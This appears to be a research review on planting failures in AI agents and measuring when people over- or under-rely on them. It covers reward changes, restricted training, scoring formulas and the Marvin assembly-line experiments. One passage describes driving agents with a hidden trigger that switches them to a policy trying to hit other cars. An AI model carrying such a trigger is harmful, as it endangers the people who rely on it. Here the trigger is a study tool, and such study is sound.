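These results don't isolate the effect of the river penalty, because the fear-water agent also had a different initial value. Sequeira and Gervasio set that value to zero to make the agent less likely to reach a lilypad by chance while exploring. With the same penalty and a high initial value, the agent might have learned to cross the river.

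The researchers recruited 82 people online and analysed the answers of 77. Participants watched side-by-side clips of the three agents, which the researchers called only "players". They said where each player spent its time and where it needed practice, and they rated its overall ability. The researchers chose the clips in 11 ways, such as by showing an agent's most common situations, its rarest ones, or the ones to which its policy assigned the lowest value. Each participant saw clips chosen in six of these ways.

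Participants who saw only clips of the agents' worst moments underrated the optimized agent and saw all three agents as similarly limited. A mixture of common and rare situations worked better. The researchers measured how far participants' answers about practice were from the truth, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. With the mixture, the distance was 0.01 for the optimized agent and 0.04 for the high-vision agent. It was 0.44 for the fear-water agent, and no other selection did better for that agent.

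The scoring probably explains part of that gap. Sequeira and Gervasio counted a region as needing practice only if the agent died there. The fear-water agent never died in the river, so a participant who correctly said it needed practice there moved the answers further from what the scoring treated as correct. The scoring also left out lives lost by running out of moves, which were 70% of the high-vision agent's losses. Participants may have understood the agents' weaknesses better than these figures indicate.

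An agent with a changed reward may also be very good at something other than what its user wants. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) trained three agents to play Pacman. One learned from the game's ordinary points, which favour eating ghosts that have turned blue. Another earned points only for eating power pills, and the third earned one point for every step it survived. The researchers preferred changing the reward to hiding information from an agent, because participants would have to work out each agent's strategy instead of looking for an object that it ignored.

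They analysed the answers of 81 participants, some of whom saw explanations of how the game would have to look for the agent to act differently. People who saw the researchers' own explanations correctly identified what mattered to 1.65 of the three agents on average, compared with 0.8 for people who saw no explanations. But they were no better at choosing which agent should play for them if they wanted a high score or a long game.

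Gajcin and Dusparic found a similar gap. They trained two agents to reach and shoot a dragon on a small grid. One kept costs low by going around walls, and the other saved time by chopping through them. Participants saw one of two kinds of explanation. They predicted the agents' actions correctly 76% of the time with the first kind and 71% with the second. But when asked to pick the agent that suited a stated aim, low cost or speed, they were right only 53% and 59% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. The agents differed most clearly at walls, so participants could have predicted many other moves without noticing what set the two apart. An experimenter who plants a specific weakness has to make sure participants see situations where it matters.

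### Restricting what the agent learns from

A driving agent that never encounters night in training has no chance to learn to drive at night. Leaving a situation out of training is, in principle, a convenient way to create a specific weakness, because researchers choose the gap and can describe it in terms participants understand. But the agent may cope with the missing situation anyway, or also get worse at others.

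Dodge trained networks against one opponent at a time, hoping to get agents with different strategic weaknesses. One opponent played only to build its own lines, and another only to block. The best network won 293 of 600 games against the six simple players. The two trained against the blocking opponent won 56 and 34, although the weaker one had trained for 86 hours, by far the longest of any. The networks also differed in their training method, so the opponent may not explain the whole difference. Total wins can't show whether an agent has a specific weakness, so a researcher has to compare its results against each kind of opponent.

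Researchers can also restrict what the agent perceives during training. Olson and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, wanted a flawed agent for Space Invaders, a game in which the player's ship shoots at descending aliens and shelters behind barriers. They tried hiding different parts of the screen:

- **Half the screen:** the agent played only in the half it could see.
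- **The barriers:** nothing changed, because the agent learned where they were anyway.
- **The bullets:** the agent spent most of the game hiding under the barriers.
- **The aliens:** the researchers could not train an agent that played well.

For the flaw, the researchers settled on hiding the agent's own ship from it. The flawed agent took 160 million game steps to train but then scored almost as well as a normal one. After watching a video of each, 36 of 60 participants picked out the flawed agent, and none could say what was wrong with it. Of the 30 people who saw the researchers' explanations, 27 picked it out.

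The flaw suited a test of explanations because it was so hard to see. It would be much less useful in a study of reliance, because someone who let the flawed agent play would lose almost nothing and so have little reason to reject it. Such a study needs an agent whose flaw worsens results in at least some situations.

*Triggered* behaviour gives researchers more direct control over when the agent's behaviour changes. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes driving agents that each combine two trained policies. The agent drives normally until a specified event, such as being in the second lane above another car, and then switches to the other policy, which in one version tries to hit other cars. Thirteen participants used one of two explanation systems to look for the trigger.

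The researchers wrote the trigger, so they knew exactly when the policy changed. Unlike an override at a chosen moment, the change happens every time the trigger event occurs, and a trained policy produces the actions that follow. But the trigger doesn't exactly match the error boundary, because a car whose new policy is to hit others may still miss them. Researchers therefore still have to check how often the switch leads to a crash.

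### Finding out where the agent fails

Researchers who change an agent's weights, rewards or training have to run it to see what happens, whereas they know in advance what a scripted failure will do. Dodge's trials show how hard the effects are to predict. One network won 290 of 600 games against the six simple players. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the layer nearest the output reduced its wins to 47, while the same noise in the layer nearest the input left it with 288. Dodge concluded that layers near the output were more sensitive. But in the larger network of the ranking study, this amount of noise did more harm in layer 1 than in layer 4 or 5. If layer 1 was nearest the input, as is usual, the pattern was reversed.

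Dodge also altered what a finished agent perceived and restricted which moves it could make. When the agent misread up to five squares, it won between 282 and 292 of 600 games, compared with 289 for the original. Forbidding it to play on one square cut its wins to 55, and forbidding five cut them to 44.

Dodge rated this method "bad" and noise "excellent", since noise gave better control over overall quality. A researcher studying when people rely on an agent might reverse those ratings, because participants can discover and use a rule like "It never plays on that square".

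To find where an altered agent fails, researchers can run it and the original agent on the same situations. They group the situations by features that participants can see, and count the failures in each group. This takes many runs, especially in situations where the agent is supposed to succeed. If it completes 200 runs without failing, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

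An agent may have natural failures even before any are planted. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025), a study of explainable reinforcement learning, reports that its agents occasionally took actions that looked poor even to someone who knew their goals.

Unplanned failures can make participants look worse than they are. Suppose researchers want a driving agent to fail only at night, but it fails on 90% of night trips and 10% of day trips. If 20 of 100 trips are at night, the agent would fail on 18 night trips and eight day trips. A participant who has learned the intended rule perfectly will take over every night and let the agent drive every day. They will let it drive on eight trips where it fails and take over on two that it would have completed. If the researchers haven't measured where the agent actually fails, they may count these ten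 trips as the participant's errors of judgement.

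## Measuring whether people rely on the agent at the right times

Once researchers know which outputs are wrong, they can score each decision to accept or reject an output. The most common scores use only tasks where the person and the agent initially gave different answers.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, had laypeople answer science questions with two options and doctors choose between four diagnoses. Each participant worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI. They answered alone, saw the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then gave a final answer. The researchers set aside the problems on which the first answer matched the AI's, because people almost always kept it. They calculated three rates from the rest:

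- switch rate = switches to the AI's answer ÷ all disagreements
- over-reliance rate = switches to a wrong AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI is wrong
- under-reliance rate = refusals to switch to a right AI answer ÷ disagreements in which the AI is right

The switch rate doesn't depend on who was right, so researchers can calculate it without knowing where the agent failed. The other two rates need known failures, and participants must not make the same mistakes. In the science task, one version of the AI was right on 71% of problems, and participants were right on 67% without it. On average, the AI would be wrong on 8.7 of 30 problems, and if the two made their mistakes independently, a participant would disagree with it on 5.8 of those. The other third of the failures would drop out of the over-reliance rate because the participant was also wrong.

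Six decisions are too few to give a reliable rate for one person, so Srinivasan and Thomason pooled decisions across participants. Pooling gives more weight to people who often disagreed with the AI. In the doctors' task, which has four options, a doctor can also switch from one wrong diagnosis to another. This counts as over-reliance, although the final answer is no worse than the first.

### Collecting a first answer

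In the *judge-advisor* procedure, people give a first answer, see advice and then give a final answer. Many studies of AI advice use it, including *More Isn't Always Better* (2026). Researchers can use the first answer to identify people who already agreed with the agent. For numerical answers, Ibrahim and colleagues point to a measure called *weight of advice*, which is the distance a person moves towards the advice divided by the distance between their first answer and the advice. Someone who first estimates 100, sees advice of 140 and settles on 110 has a weight of advice of 10 ÷ 40, or 0.25.

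But a person who has just committed to an answer may be reluctant to give it up. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries of customer reviews, offers indirect evidence for this. Summaries shown after the reviews often didn't change people's opinions, while people agreed more with summaries they saw first. However, the reviews also gave people information, so commitment may not be the whole explanation.

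Researchers don't have to ask for a first answer immediately before showing the advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a colonoscopy study in which doctors judged the same video clips twice, first without AI advice and then with it at least two weeks later. Some of their answers would presumably have changed over that time even without the advice.

The other option is a control group that never sees the advice. Suppose 40% of the control group choose the answer that the agent wrongly recommends, and 70% of people who see the recommendation do. The advice raised the share by 30 percentage points out of a possible 60, so the estimated over-reliance rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Berger and colleagues used this method for datasets without first answers. It gives a rate for the group but can't identify which people switched.

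### Separating judgment from willingness to accept

Suppose Ana and Ben each complete the same 20 two-option tasks, and their first answers differ from the agent's on all of them. The agent is right on 16 tasks, so Ana and Ben are right on the other four. Ana then accepts the 16 right outputs, while Ben accepts 13 right ones and three wrong ones. Both have a switch rate of 80%, which matches the agent's accuracy, but only Ana can tell good output from bad. Ben's over-reliance rate is 75% (he accepted 3 of the 4 wrong outputs), and his under-reliance rate is 19% (he rejected 3 of the 16 right ones). Someone who picked 16 outputs at random would do about as well as Ben, accepting 12.8 right ones and 3.2 wrong ones on average.

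*Signal detection theory* puts a number on this difference. Let *H* be the share of right outputs that a person accepts and *F* the share of wrong outputs they accept, which is the over-reliance rate. Two formulas then separate judgment from willingness to accept:

- sensitivity: *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)
- response bias: *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. A *d′* of 0 means that the person accepts right and wrong outputs at the same rate. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept, and a positive *c* means a tendency to reject. The best value of *c* depends on how often the agent is right and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

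Ana's rates are 1 and 0, and *z* is infinite for both. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing how well job candidates work with AI, recommends the usual correction of adding 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Ana's *H* becomes 16.5 ÷ 17 and her *F* becomes 0.5 ÷ 5, which gives a *d′* of 3.17. Ben's *d′* is 0.30.

With only four wrong outputs, a single decision can change these scores a lot. If Ben had rejected one more wrong output, his *d′* would have been 0.82. The correction also distorts the score when there are many more right outputs than wrong ones. Chloe, who accepts all 20, gets a *d′* of 0.61, twice Ben's, although she has not told right outputs from wrong ones. Using equal numbers of right and wrong outputs removes that distortion, but the agent must then fail half the time. Peh and colleagues recommend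 estimating sensitivity across several test items. They also place true but surprising statements beside the errors, so that someone who rejects anything odd does not score well.

Berger and colleagues applied signal detection to ten datasets of more than 41,000 decisions on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When people disagreed with the AI, they switched to its answer 34% of the time if it was right and kept their own answer 80% of the time if it was wrong. Those averages correspond to a *d′* of about 0.43, which means people were poor at telling good advice from bad, and a *c* of about 0.63, which means they were reluctant to take advice of either kind.

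These people missed the correct answer in about 14% of all cases because they rejected right advice, and in fewer than 3% because they accepted wrong advice. They disagreed with the AI when it was right in 21% of all cases, and when it was wrong in 13%. The over-reliance rate of 20% would, on its own, have made them look like good judges of the AI's advice, because it leaves out the right advice they rejected.

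### Relying too much, or on the wrong outputs

Signal detection treats every mistake of the same kind as equally serious. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, measure reliance by what it costs instead. They define a person's reliance level as the probability of choosing the agent's answer when it differs from their own, which is the switch rate under another name. They then compare four scores:

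- *R*₀, the better of always following the agent and always following the person's first answer
- *R*, the score of an ideal decision-maker who makes the best use of the available information on every task
- *Rᵐ*, the ideal decision-maker's score if they had to follow the agent as often as the person did
- *B*, the person's actual score

The most anyone can gain by choosing between the answers is *R* − *R*₀. Guo and colleagues divide the person's shortfall into two parts and express each as a share of that gain:

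- reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)
- discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) ÷ (*R* − *R*₀)

Suppose each correct final answer in the 20-task example earns one point, and the information on screen is enough to identify every failure. Then *R* is 20 and *R*₀, the score for always following the agent, is 16. The table also includes Dan, who accepts only ten outputs, all correct.

| User | Right outputs accepted (of 16) | Wrong outputs accepted (of 4) | Correct final answers | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
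|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 16 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 13 | 3 | 14 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Chloe | 16 | 4 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | 10 | 0 | 14 | 1.5 | 0 |

Ben and Dan have the same score but need different help. Dan should accept more outputs. Ben already accepts the right number but needs to learn which ones to accept. Until he does, he would be better off accepting everything, as Chloe does.

Guo and colleagues found Ben's problem in an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions. The experimenters had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. People did follow it more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

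A second reanalysis shows how the choice of task can cause problems. In the original study, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone were right 51% of the time, so even an ideal decision-maker could barely do better than always following the AI.

The third experiment is relevant to whether to ask participants for their own answer first. Participants predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Some made their own prediction before seeing the AI's, while others saw the AI's from the start. Those who answered first had lower reliance loss but slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first apparently changed how much they relied on the AI without helping them choose when to do so.

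The ideal score is hard to calculate when every task is different, because an ideal decision-maker fitted to the same data can memorise the answers. Guo and colleagues give an upper estimate that allows memorisation and a lower one that groups similar tasks.

This standard is also fair only if participants know what the ideal decision-maker knows. In a 2024 blog post, Jessica Hullman, a co-author of the framework, describes a check of 35 studies that claimed to find flawed decisions. Only six gave participants enough information to work out the best decision. If researchers reward correct answers but never tell participants how often the agent is right, a cautious participant may be acting sensibly on their own guess of that rate.

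### Agents that act over time

When an agent drives a car or works through a list of orders, the person has to decide whether to leave it in control, rather than whether to accept a single answer. Over-reliance is then the share of failures in which the person does not take over in time, and under-reliance is the share of stretches in which they take over although the agent would have succeeded. Peh and colleagues use a similar approach to score candidates who supervise an agent, counting it as a false alarm when a candidate holds or cancels an action that breaks no written rule.

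Once a person takes over, nobody sees what the agent would have done, so researchers may never know whether the person needed to intervene in a natural failure. Planting the failure lets them know, provided they decide beforehand when the first sign of trouble appears and when it becomes too late to act. If the person intervenes outside that window, researchers can rerun a simulation from the same point with the agent still in control.

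A capable agent may make no mistakes for a supervisor to stop. Peh and colleagues ran an agent on a scripted series of messages that included demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. It made no refunds or wrong cancellations, even when its own instructions were a single line.

Researchers can also stop the agent and ask people what it will do next. Koujalgi, Anderson and colleagues (2025), in *How to Measure Human-AI Prediction Accuracy in Explainable AI Systems*, did this with 86 people who watched an agent play four-in-a-row on a board of 36 squares. They divided the participants into eight groups that saw different explanations, or none. If a group of 11 guessed at random among the 36 squares, it would average about 0.3 correct predictions, so a group that partly understood the agent might score zero, the same as a group that didn't understand it at all.

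They therefore gave partial credit based on the agent's own estimate of how good each move was:

- loss in value = the agent's estimate for its chosen move − its estimate for the predicted move
- loss in rank = the number of places between the two moves in the agent's ranking

Suppose the agent rates its best three moves at 0.60, 0.58 and 0.20. Someone who predicts the second is off by 0.02 in value and one place in rank, and someone who predicts the third is off by 0.40 and two places. This measure works only for agents that score all their options. It also measures whether people know what the agent will do, not whether they know if it will be right. A person may foresee a bad move and think it is a good one, or expect a failure without knowing which move the agent will make. Researchers who want to study reliance therefore also have to ask participants whether the action will work.

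The final result of the task is what users care about most, but it mixes reliance with ability. For two-option tasks, Berger and colleagues give the expected accuracy of a person with an adviser as

*pq* + *p*(1 − *q*)(1 − *F*) + (1 − *p*)*qH*,

where *p* is the person's accuracy alone, *q* is the agent's, and *H* and *F* apply to disagreements. With *p* = 0.7, *q* = 0.8 and the average rates from their datasets (*H* = 0.34, *F* = 0.20), final accuracy is 75%, below the agent's own 80%. If the agent's accuracy rises to 90%, final accuracy rises to 78%, although people rely on it exactly as before. Researchers who compare final results therefore have to give each group an agent with the same failures.

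We also learn little about a person from a good result if the agent could have achieved it alone. Peh and colleagues define an item's *AI floor* as the success rate of someone who just sends the AI's output, and they estimate it by running the AI on the task several times. If copying fails in all five runs, its true success rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

### Why trust questionnaires are not enough

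In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who scored higher on a trust questionnaire were more likely to follow the AI's advice, but the correlation was 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. Trust can also change while reliance stays the same. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites a study in which radiologists rated identical advice lower when it was labeled as coming from an AI, but relied on it just as much.

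Srinivasan and Thomason report much higher correlations, from 0.80 to 0.95, between trust on a scale from 0 to 10 and the switch rate on the next problem. But they first averaged the decisions made at each level of trust, which removes most of the differences between individual decisions.

Even a questionnaire that predicted the switch rate perfectly would not show whether people switched at the right times. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when their trust was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low, compared with 40% otherwise. Higher trust went with accepting more of the AI's diagnoses, both right and wrong, so trust resembles the response bias *c* more than the sensitivity *d′*.

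### Outputs that are partly right

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring acceptance component by component when a language model's output is only partly right. Researchers can divide the output into claims, then calculate over-reliance as the share of false claims that remain in the person's final work, and under-reliance as the share of true claims that the person removes or spoils. Peh and colleagues similarly score how well a candidate checks an AI's draft. To pass, the candidate must both correct the errors and leave the correct content alone.

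Omissions need a separate score because a person can't delete something that isn't there. The researcher has to record what the agent left out and check whether the person added it.

Ibrahim and colleagues also suggest *edit distance*, which measures how much of the text a person changed. It is easy to calculate for any document but can mislead researchers who use it alone. Someone who rephrases every sentence but keeps a wrong price has a much larger edit distance than someone who corrects only the price. In a long conversation, the agent may influence how a person frames the problem before there is any text to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues propose tracking reliance from turn to turn, which would show whether an early suggestion anchored later decisions.

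Some answers, such as career advice, have no clear standard of correctness. One proposal is to judge reliance on them by its outcome. Over-reliance then means relying on the model and not achieving the goal, and under-reliance means missing the goal when relying on the model would have achieved it. Identifying under-reliance therefore requires knowing what would have happened if the person had relied on the model. Outcomes may also take weeks to appear.

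### Simulated users

All these measures require human participants, so researchers have asked whether language models could replace them. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) tested this against results from *Rel-A.I.*, a 2025 study. In that study, 50 people saw the beginning of an agent's answer, such as "I'm certain it's", and chose whether to rely on the rest or look the answer up. The study reported 15 reliance rates, ranging from 6% to 90%, one for each combination of five subject areas and three levels of expressed certainty.

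The best of the simulated users missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points, while a second study with the same number of people would be expected to miss them by about 2.5. But the larger models ranked the 15 conditions in roughly the right order, mainly because they relied more on confident answers, as people did. They were worse at reproducing differences between subjects such as mathematics and law. The best model's average error on these differences was 8.3 points, and assuming no difference would have given an error of 4.6.

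Wang and Hu tested only open models from 2024 with at most 72 billion parameters, so newer models may do better. But participants in *Rel-A.I.* never saw the complete answer, and its reliance rates do not separate right answers from wrong ones. Even a model that matched those rates perfectly would reproduce only people's willingness to rely on an agent, not their ability to tell when it fails.

Careless users may be especially hard to simulate. When Peh and colleagues told an AI to play candidates who shared too much private information or checked too much, it still mostly acted carefully. They concluded that planting a fault in otherwise good work would test their scoring better.

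## Failure patterns that users can learn

People who can't check an agent's output directly can still judge when to accept it if they can see a pattern in the agent's failures. Bansal and colleagues studied how the parsimony and stochasticity of the error boundary, and the dimensionality of the task, affect how easily people learn such a pattern.

*Parsimony* is how simply a person could describe the error boundary. If the tool that advises doctors on readmissions errs only on young patients with low blood pressure, its error boundary is more parsimonious than if it also errs on old patients with high blood pressure. Bansal and colleagues write such rules as logical formulas:

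- (age = young AND blood pressure = low)
- (age = young AND blood pressure = low) OR (age = old AND blood pressure = high)

Each condition, such as "age = young", is a *literal*, and a group of literals joined by AND is a *conjunction*. The shorter formula has one conjunction and the longer one has two. The researchers chose this form because it let them make a rule more complex one piece at a time, though a real system's error boundary may not fit any such formula.

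*Stochasticity* is how often the agent's successes and failures break the rule. If the tool is usually wrong about young patients with low blood pressure but right for one in ten of them, a doctor who follows the rule will reject some good advice. *Dimensionality* is the number of features that describe each case. A doctor who sees forty test results has many more possible patterns to consider than one who sees only age and blood pressure.

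### The assembly-line game

The experiments with Marvin, the agent that judged objects on an assembly line, ran on CAJA, an open-source web game. A companion study, *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019), describes the game's design. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, labelled 100 objects as defective or not. They could see features such as an object's size, colour and shape, but only Marvin had access to its contents. Workers who declined Marvin's label pressed "Compute" to get the correct one.

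The correct labels were random, so nobody could learn to recognise a defective object. The researchers told workers how accurate Marvin was and what each decision paid, so workers only had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

A correct acceptance earned 4 cents and a wrong one cost 16, so accepting paid only if Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. The penalty gave workers a reason to look for the pattern. Marvin was right on 80 of 100 objects, so someone who accepted everything would earn nothing. If a wrong acceptance had cost only 4 cents, the threshold would have been 50%, and accepting everything would have earned $2.40, three quarters of what someone who knew the rule could earn.

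For each version of the game, the researchers hired 25 workers and paid them about $20 an hour on average. To remove spam, they discarded the lowest-scoring quarter, which left about 19 workers per condition. But workers can also score low because they tried and failed to find the pattern, so the results probably overstate how well people in general would learn. This bias affects comparisons between conditions less, because the researchers cut the same share from each.

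Some features are also more noticeable than others, so the researchers gave different workers equivalent rules. For example, Marvin might err on red squares for one worker and on blue circles for another.

### How one worker found the rule

Bansal's dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), which includes both studies, traces one worker's decisions over 100 rounds. The worker could see three features, and Marvin was wrong on every small circle and right on everything else.

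The worker accepted Marvin's label for a small red circle, lost 16 cents, and declined the next one. They then took colour to be part of the rule and started declining red circles in general, but accepted Marvin's label for small blue circles three times before learning to decline those too. Later they accepted one more small red circle. After that they declined every small circle, whatever its colour, and made the best choice each time. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. The five wrong acceptances cost 80 cents, as much as 20 correct ones earn.

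A mental model can be wrong by being too narrow (*over-fitted*) or too broad (*over-generalised*). This worker's early belief that Marvin failed on small red circles was over-fitted, which leads to over-reliance. Believing that Marvin fails on everything small is over-generalised and leads to under-reliance.

With these payoffs, distrusting Marvin too narrowly loses more money than distrusting it too broadly. Suppose each of the three features has two possible values and the eight kinds of object are equally common. Someone who distrusts Marvin on everything small needlessly declines small squares, which are a quarter of all objects, and gives up 4 cents on each, an average of 1 cent per object. Someone who distrusts it only on small red circles accepts small blue circles, which are an eighth of all objects, and loses 16 cents on each, an average of 2 cents per object.

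Other workers also learned. On average, their earnings got closer to what they could have earned with full knowledge of the rule as the game went on.

In the companion study, the researchers asked workers when they thought Marvin was wrong, and graded the answers without looking at anyone's score. Workers who correctly described the rule for Marvin's errors earned the most, those who described part of it earned less, and those who were wrong or unsure earned the least. This suggests that knowing the rule raised earnings, although attentive workers may have been better at both describing the rule and playing the game.

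### Longer rules and more features

To test parsimony, Bansal and colleagues compared a rule with one conjunction, such as "red and square", to a rule with two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". They measured earnings over the last 50 rounds, after workers had had time to learn. Workers earned less with two conjunctions. They also generally earned less as the number of visible features rose.

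The number of possible rules helps to explain both results. If each feature has two values, there are 12 possible rules of the form "red and square" with three features and 84 with seven. If Marvin's rule combines two such conjunctions, there are 66 possible pairs with three features and 3,486 with seven. Workers saw only 100 objects, and Marvin was right about most of them.

But adding conditions to a rule did not always make it harder. When the rule was a single conjunction and the number of visible features stayed the same, workers earned more as the researchers added conditions. Bansal and colleagues attribute this to the errors becoming more specific.

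The number of possible rules can't explain that result, because seven two-valued features allow 448 six-literal rules but only 84 two-literal rules. A two-literal rule covers 32 of the 128 possible kinds of object, while a six-literal rule covers only two. If Marvin still fails on a fifth of the objects a worker sees, those two kinds must make up a fifth of those objects, so the worker can learn to recognise both kinds on sight without working out a rule.

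If all 128 kinds are equally common instead, Marvin fails on fewer than 2% of objects, and a worker who accepts everything earns almost the maximum. Scores rise in both cases. If researchers want people to learn where an agent fails, these results favour planting failures in one narrow, recognisable kind of case over spreading them across several.

### Failures that break the rule

In the experiments described so far, Marvin failed on every object that fitted the rule and on no others. To test the effect of randomness, the researchers varied Marvin's failure rate both on objects that fitted the rule and on those that didn't. The table shows the four conditions and how much a worker would gain or lose on average by accepting Marvin's label.

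| Failure rate outside the rule | Failure rate inside the rule | Accepting outside the rule | Accepting inside the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In every condition, the best strategy is to accept outside the rule and press Compute inside it. In the three conditions where Marvin never failed outside the rule, the share of workers who chose correctly rose over time, and the trend reached 100%. In the *two-sided* condition, where Marvin sometimes failed outside the rule as well, the share stayed close to 50%, about chance. The researchers had already removed the lowest-scoring quarter of workers.

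Two-sided randomness, where Marvin sometimes succeeds on small circles and sometimes fails on other objects, makes each failure less informative. When Marvin fails only on small circles, a worker can look for what the failures have in common. Suppose instead that a fifth of the objects are small circles, and Marvin fails on 85% of them and 15% of the rest. Out of 100 objects, Marvin will fail on an average of 17 small circles and 12 other objects. Twelve of the 29 failures then don't fit the pattern, and a worker who starts declining large squares after one of them has learned the wrong rule.

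The worker also has to be more certain that an object is outside the rule before accepting. With a clean rule, accepting pays if the worker is more than 80% sure. In the two-sided condition, Marvin is right only 85% of the time even outside the rule, just above the 80% threshold, so the worker has to be about 93% sure. Perfect knowledge of the rule is also worth less, an average of $0.80 in the example with 100 objects, compared with $3.20 when the rule is clean.

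Smaller rewards alone don't explain the poor results. In the companion study, the researchers divided each score by what the best strategy would have earned in the same condition. These adjusted scores still fell as failures became more random, and fell much further in the two-sided condition. Workers may still have tried less hard to find a rule that would earn them so little.

Bansal and colleagues also conclude that randomness inside the rule made it harder for workers to trust Marvin. They note that the 70% condition had more rounds in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of workers accepted its label. Those refusals may partly reflect good judgment. In this condition Marvin was right about 30% of the objects inside the rule, far below the 80% needed to make accepting worthwhile, so a worker who knew the rule perfectly would have declined Marvin's label for all of them.

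Retraining an agent to fail on purpose can easily produce two-sided failures. For example, a driving agent meant to fail only at night might fail on 90% of night trips and 10% of day trips, which is close to the condition in which people barely learned. Researchers who want a learnable pattern therefore have to keep natural failures rare when the agent is supposed to succeed.

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real system's failures may look random:

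- A model may use a simple general rule that gets some borderline cases wrong.
- The outcome itself may be partly unpredictable from the data the model has.
- The person may not see the features that separate the failures from the successes.

The last of these limits how far designers can simplify a display. Suppose Marvin fails on small circles that contain glass, and 70% of small circles do. Someone who can see the contents can learn a rule with no exceptions, but someone who can see only size, colour and shape faces the same randomness as workers in the 70% condition. Hiding features reduces the number of patterns a person has to consider, but it can also hide the feature that predicts failure.

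### When an update moves the failures

People who have learned an agent's failures can be misled if those failures change. Bansal and colleagues tested this by extending the game to 150 rounds and updating Marvin at round 75. The update raised Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but its effect on the error boundary varied between groups of workers.

In the *compatible* update, Marvin made no new kinds of error. For example, if it had failed on blue squares, it might now fail only on small blue squares. In the *incompatible* update, it failed on objects it had judged correctly before. A third group got a more accurate Marvin with the same rule as before.

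Compatible updates raised workers' earnings. After the incompatible update, workers earned less than projected with the old, less accurate Marvin, and they had to learn the new rule before their performance stabilised. That projection was based on the earlier experiments and assumed that workers had stopped improving by round 75. If they would have kept improving, the comparison understates the loss.

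Under these payoffs, a better agent can produce worse results. Suppose Marvin used to fail on the 20 blue squares among 100 objects. A worker who knew this accepted the other 80 labels and earned $3.20. After an incompatible update, Marvin judges the blue squares correctly but fails on 15 small red circles. A worker who keeps to the old rule still accepts 80 labels, but only 65 are right, so they earn 65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents. If a compatible update instead left Marvin failing on only 15 of the blue squares, the worker would still earn $3.20 by keeping to the old rule, and $3.40 once they learned the new failure pattern.

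Bansal and colleagues define a score for how well an update preserves what users have learned:

compatibility = inputs that both versions get right ÷ inputs that the old version gets right

In the example, the incompatible update scores 65 ÷ 80, or 81%. The researchers then measured the compatibility of ordinary machine-learning models that predicted reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. They trained each model on 200 examples and again on 5,000. The extra data improved every model's predictions, but compatibility ranged from 40% to 76%. In the worst case, an improved model for predicting hospital deaths was wrong on 60% of the cases the old one had got right.

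Developers can reduce this problem by penalising new errors during training. The researchers replaced the usual training loss *L*, which measures how far a model's predictions are from the truth, with

*L* + λ*D*,

where *D* is the same loss counted only on examples that the old version got right, and λ sets how much those examples matter. Raising λ makes the new model more compatible but can make it less accurate. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility at little cost in accuracy, but high compatibility often required a larger sacrifice.

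These models were small by 2026 standards, but the same problem can still affect a study that uses a commercial language model if the provider updates it after participants have begun to learn where it fails.

### Errors in a consistent direction

Workers who learned Marvin's rule could predict when Marvin would be wrong. An agent can also be wrong in a predictable way, which lets people correct its errors. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, studied this with 30 participants, mostly postgraduate students, who played a game of shooting down missiles before they hit a city. An agent aimed the gun and the participant fired it, but participants could take over the aiming at any time.

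The researchers built four imperfect agents. In simulations without a person, two hit about 70% of missiles and two hit about 30%. At each level, one agent's aim varied at random around the target. The other's aim also varied, but it was consistently off in one direction, such as above and to the right. The researchers picked that direction at random for each participant and kept it the same. Participants also played alone and with an agent that aimed perfectly.

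Each session had three 90-second rounds of increasing difficulty. The table gives the averages. Workload and trust scores come from questionnaires, with trust rated on a scale from 1 to 11.

| Agent | Missiles hit | Seconds the participant spent aiming | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better, predictable | 82% | 5.3 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Better, unpredictable | 72% | 10.6 | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Worse, predictable | 60% | 24.2 | 14.6 | 2.2 |
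| Worse, unpredictable | 58% | 27.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 |
| Perfect | 98% | 1.0 | 4.8 | 10.6 |
| None | 64% | 25.1 | – | – |

With the better agents, predictability helped a great deal. Participants hit more missiles with the predictable agent, although they spent half as long correcting it. They did barely better with the unpredictable agent than it had done alone in the simulations.

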